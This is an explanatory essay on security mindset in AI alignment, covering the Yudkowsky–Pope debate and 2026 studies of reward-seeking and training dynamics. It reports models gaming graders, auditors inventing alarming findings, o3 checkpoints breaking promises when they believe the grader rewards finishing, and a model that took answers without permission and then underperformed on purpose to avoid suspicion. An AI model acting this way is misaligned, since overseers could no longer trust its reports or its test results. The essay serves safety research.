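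Some readers of the dialogue doubted that its two parts are distinct and thought they were points on one scale. Others noted that security engineers often want a working exploit before they treat a flaw as urgent. Security engineers are less strict in practice than Yudkowsky describes, although hashing passwords is standard.

### The argument for using it in alignment

The argument has three premises:

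1. Strong optimisation finds flaws that a system's designers missed.
2. Optimisation aimed at the wrong goal behaves like an attacker, because it uses those flaws.
3. Against an attacker, only designs that rest on few assumptions hold.

If all three are true, a system that might optimise strongly for the wrong goal needs a design that relies on few assumptions.

Optimisation here means any search for outcomes that score highly on some measure, whether or not a mind does the searching. MIRI's dialogue argues that security is difficult because something is selecting for the rare states in which a system misbehaves, whether or not that something is a human enemy. Its sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), adds that the security mindset matters most for systems so new that nobody can look up the best practices.

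### One bad input in a million

Suppose a model misbehaves on one possible input in a million. If people send it 10,000 random queries, the chance that at least one causes misbehaviour is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. If an attacker with no skill sends ten million random queries, the chance is about 99.995%, and on average ten of them succeed. A skilled attacker may need far fewer. If he can use the model's replies to narrow the search to a region where bad inputs are a thousand times as common, he needs about 693 tries for an even chance of success, instead of about 693,000.

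An average-case analysis multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses, which gives 0.01 expected failures for the 10,000 queries. This is the right calculation if nothing selects the inputs. A worst-case analysis of the same model and flaw depends instead on whether anyone could reach a bad input at all.

Heavy use can have a similar effect to an attack. If an assistant fails on one in a million queries and answers ten million a day, it will fail about ten times a day without anyone trying to break it. But those failures happen at arbitrary moments, and many will do little harm, whereas an attacker waits until a failure would benefit him.

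Worst-case reasoning is also restrictive, since a developer who refused to release any model with a single bad input would never release one. Whether that restriction is justified depends on whether something is searching for the bad inputs.

### "Thinking back"

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the risk of AI doom at around 5%, argued in 2023 that AI safety usually has no adversary. He reasoned that a security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But a training method that gives a model good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because the laws that govern training don't adapt to the method. When one reader replied that security differs from ordinary software engineering because the system is "thinking back", Pope answered that the laws of training don't think back.

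Pope accepted that users attack models, but argued that the model doesn't join the attack, since ChatGPT did not steer ordinary conversations towards jailbreaking itself. He also denied that good values require resistance to every possible input. Enough pain or exhaustion would make anyone act badly, yet we don't conclude that everyone is immoral. For Pope, the test is whether a person or model tries to avoid such situations. He added that nobody would raise a child with the security mindset.

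He also objected that machine learning tolerates changes that would break a program. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance. They can fine-tune copies of a model on different tasks, add together the resulting changes to the weights, and get one model that does several of the tasks. Cryptography tolerates such changes less well. Websites add a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. If a programmer adds the salt after hashing instead, the salt is nearly useless.

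Another reader replied that the changes to models aren't random either, and that random changes would damage a network too. Some changes in security are also harmless. For instance, a site can put the salt before or after the password, as long as it hashes them together. The "little loss of performance" in Pope's comparison is an average, so a developer can learn almost nothing from it about one input in a million. A model can also lose its values while keeping its abilities. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o still answered questions fluently, but some of its answers were malicious.

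One reader argued that training searches for a program that scores well, and that this program might reason against its developers even though the search does not. Developers would therefore need the security mindset when they choose the training data and the score, because after training it may be too late. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he denied that this possibility makes today's research adversarial. He said the aim should be to avoid creating hostile systems, which Yudkowsky also wants.

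Pope and this reader therefore disagreed mostly about how many choices of data and score would produce a misaligned model, though neither had a way to count them. The reader thought most choices would. Pope pointed to the progress large pretrained models had made in working out what people mean from a few examples.

Pope's figure of 99% also assumes that nothing selects for failures. Suppose a developer uses his method to train 100 models independently and releases the one with the best test results. The chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The risk of releasing a misaligned model stays at 1% if misaligned models score the same as the others, but rises to 63% if they cheat on the test and always come top. Few developers train 100 finished models, but they do compare many settings and keep the ones that score best.

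### Where the two fields overlap

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has argued that alignment problems and security problems largely coincide. If some input makes a model act against its developers' wishes, and strangers can choose its inputs, that alignment problem is also a security problem. The converse is less reliable, because a string of near-meaningless tokens that took an attacker days to find may never turn up in ordinary use. A model could be vulnerable to such strings and still behave well for everyone else.

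Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has pointed out that computer security, unlike AI safety, deals with systems whose parts people can understand individually. This difference bears on the third premise. The designer of the password system knows what the hash function and the login code do, so she can write down what each part assumes and look for an assumption to remove. Nobody can do this for the billions of weights in a model, so the advice to rest a design on few assumptions is hard to follow there. The advice applies well to the runtime, whose parts are ordinary code.

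### Three candidates for the adversary

In AI safety, "adversary" may mean an outside attacker, a training process that exploits its grader (the program or model that scores its outputs), or a model with aims of its own. The premises of the analogy with computer security hold to different degrees for each.

| | Finds flaws the designers missed | Uses them as an attacker would | Only designs with few assumptions hold |
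|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Training process | Yes, in the grader | Only where this raises the reward | No, because developers can fix the grader and start again |
| Model with its own aims | If it is capable enough | Yes, and it could wait for a good moment | Probably |

When the adversary is an outside attacker, adaptive attacks on published defences amply support the first two premises. The third is slightly too strong even in this case, because Anthropic's classifiers rest on many unwritten assumptions and have still held up fairly well against determined attackers.

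A training process acts as an adversary only to the grader. For example, in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden misbehaviour. They first tried a reward based on how concerning the findings looked, then a simpler reward for investigating models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. Training exploited both rewards, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established.

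Their third design, which was more robust, had a judge compare two investigations of the same model. They also had to include models with nothing to hide, to stop the auditor from raising false alarms. The finished auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers lost some training runs because of the two flawed graders, whereas an outside attacker who found two flaws in a bank's website would have kept the stolen money.

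This case also shows where Pope's point about training applies. Training does adapt to a check if the check's result affects the reward. Suppose a detector catches 99% of cheating answers and the developer penalises those. The 1% it misses still earn the full reward, so training makes that kind of cheating more common, and the detector then catches less than 99% of the cheating that remains. The detector is now in the same position as Pope's security measure. If the developer instead keeps the detector out of training and only uses it to examine the finished model, training has not favoured cheating that evades it. That advantage shrinks if the developer keeps retraining until the detector finds nothing.

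### Whose side o3 takes

A training process that exploits its grader might leave the model with only a few bad habits. It might also produce a model that works out what the grader rewards and does that, which researchers call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model is hard to recognise because it behaves identically to a well-aligned one when the grader rewards what the developer intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The work came from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and OpenAI. For a trivial matter such as whether Python code should use single or double quotation marks, the method works like this:

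1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, describing a world in which the grader rewards single quotes and OpenAI's leadership wants double quotes.
2. The researchers train one copy of the tested model on these documents, and another copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses single quotes.

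If *r*₁ is the rate of single quotes when the grader supposedly favours them, and *r*₂ the rate when the leadership does, the score is

Δ = ln(*r*₁/(1 − *r*₁)) − ln(*r*₂/(1 − *r*₂))

A positive score means the model sides with the grader. The score uses log odds so that it stays useful when a rate is already close to 0% or 100% and can't move much further.

The experiment gives users and graders opposing preferences because a model told only that graders like single quotes might infer that users like them too, and use them to be helpful. The researchers conveyed the preferences through training documents because a model may recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test. Some models did recognise the test, and sided with users because they expected a grader to reward that.

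To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible, but a method biased towards graders would produce the same result. Such a bias would matter less when comparing stages of one training run, since it should affect every stage.

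The main experiment compared four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Later checkpoints were more likely to side with the grader, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the fine-tuning documents set two of the other parties against each other, the scores changed little across checkpoints, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The trend was strong on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

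The researchers then studied honesty instead of quotation marks. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish the job only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The formula above gives a score of about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and about 4.2 for the late one. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, produced a similar pattern.

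The right-hand column is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests. Promise-breaking in that column fell from 24% to 9% with training, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended largely on its belief that the grader wanted honesty. Before reading any documents, it broke its promise about as often as when it believed that finishing was what counted. A developer who saw only the right-hand column would miss this and think that training had made the model more honest.

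Training that directly rewards cheating strengthens a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. The average shift was 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the original. In the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points in the version trained to cheat and 2 in the original, so the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

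These results come from coding tasks and unreleased OpenAI checkpoints, but Højmark and colleagues also collected signs of the same tendency in other companies' models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. A Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Pope was right in 2023 that ChatGPT wasn't trying to jailbreak itself, but some models now look for ways around the people checking them.

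### Which traits training favours

Training can favour reward-seeking without anyone intending it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes a trait. In its simplest form, the change in the share of answers that have a trait is

Cov(*w*, *s*)/*w̄*

Here *s* is 1 for an answer that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, *w* is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Cov, the covariance, is positive if answers with the trait tend to get larger factors.

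Suppose half of a model's answers come from reasoning about the grader. These pass 60% of the time, and the others pass 40% of the time. Training multiplies the probability of each passing answer by 1.1 and of each failing answer by 0.9. The average factor is 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.02 for answers that come from this reasoning and 0.98 for the rest. The covariance between the reasoning and the factor is 0.01, and the mean factor *w̄* is 1, so one update raises the share of answers that come from reasoning about the grader from 50% to 51%. If the pass rates stayed the same, the share would reach about 98% after 100 updates.

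The paper tests the equation on a model so small that the researchers could list every answer. They rewarded answers for quality and varied how closely a trait correlated with it. Traits became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the equation tracked these changes very well. This supports the reader who wrote of systems thinking back, because traits that go along with a high score are reliably favoured even though nothing in the calculation thinks.

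Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training. The framework is meant to let people test claims about those pressures that they now mostly just argue about.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reward-seeking over ordinary skill. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a developer spreads 10,000 updates over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced about 100 times, while a strategy that works on all of them, such as working out what the grader will reward, is reinforced 10,000 times. In the toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare. This is a problem for developers because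 they usually correct a bad shortcut by making training more varied. But variety also strengthens good strategies that work across many tasks, such as arithmetic and reading instructions carefully. Whether reward-seeking dominates in a real model depends on how much it adds to the score once the model is already competent, which a toy model can't establish.

### Aims that outlast the grader

None of this shows that any model has aims of its own. A model might pursue reward as an end in itself or to protect some other aim, for instance by behaving well so that nobody retrains it. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition does not distinguish these cases. While a grader is present, both kinds of model do what they believe it rewards, so both would break the promise in one condition and keep it in the other.

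The Price equation can't distinguish the two kinds of model either. If they score equally well, selection favors neither, and their proportions don't change. Which kind is more common would then depend on what the models learned before reinforcement learning, and these studies didn't measure that.

The difference matters most when supervision ends. Without a grader watching, a model that wants only reward has no particular goal, and its behaviour is hard to predict. A model with a further aim would have less reason to behave well and might act on that aim. It could also remember which attempts failed, if the runtime gave it a memory, and wait until an attempt was likely to succeed. Repairing one flaw at a time would work badly against such a model, for the reasons Yudkowsky gives.

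An experiment to separate the two would have to convince a model that no grader could affect it, then give it something to gain. This is difficult with models that can tell a test from real use, since the model most worth catching would be the hardest to convince.
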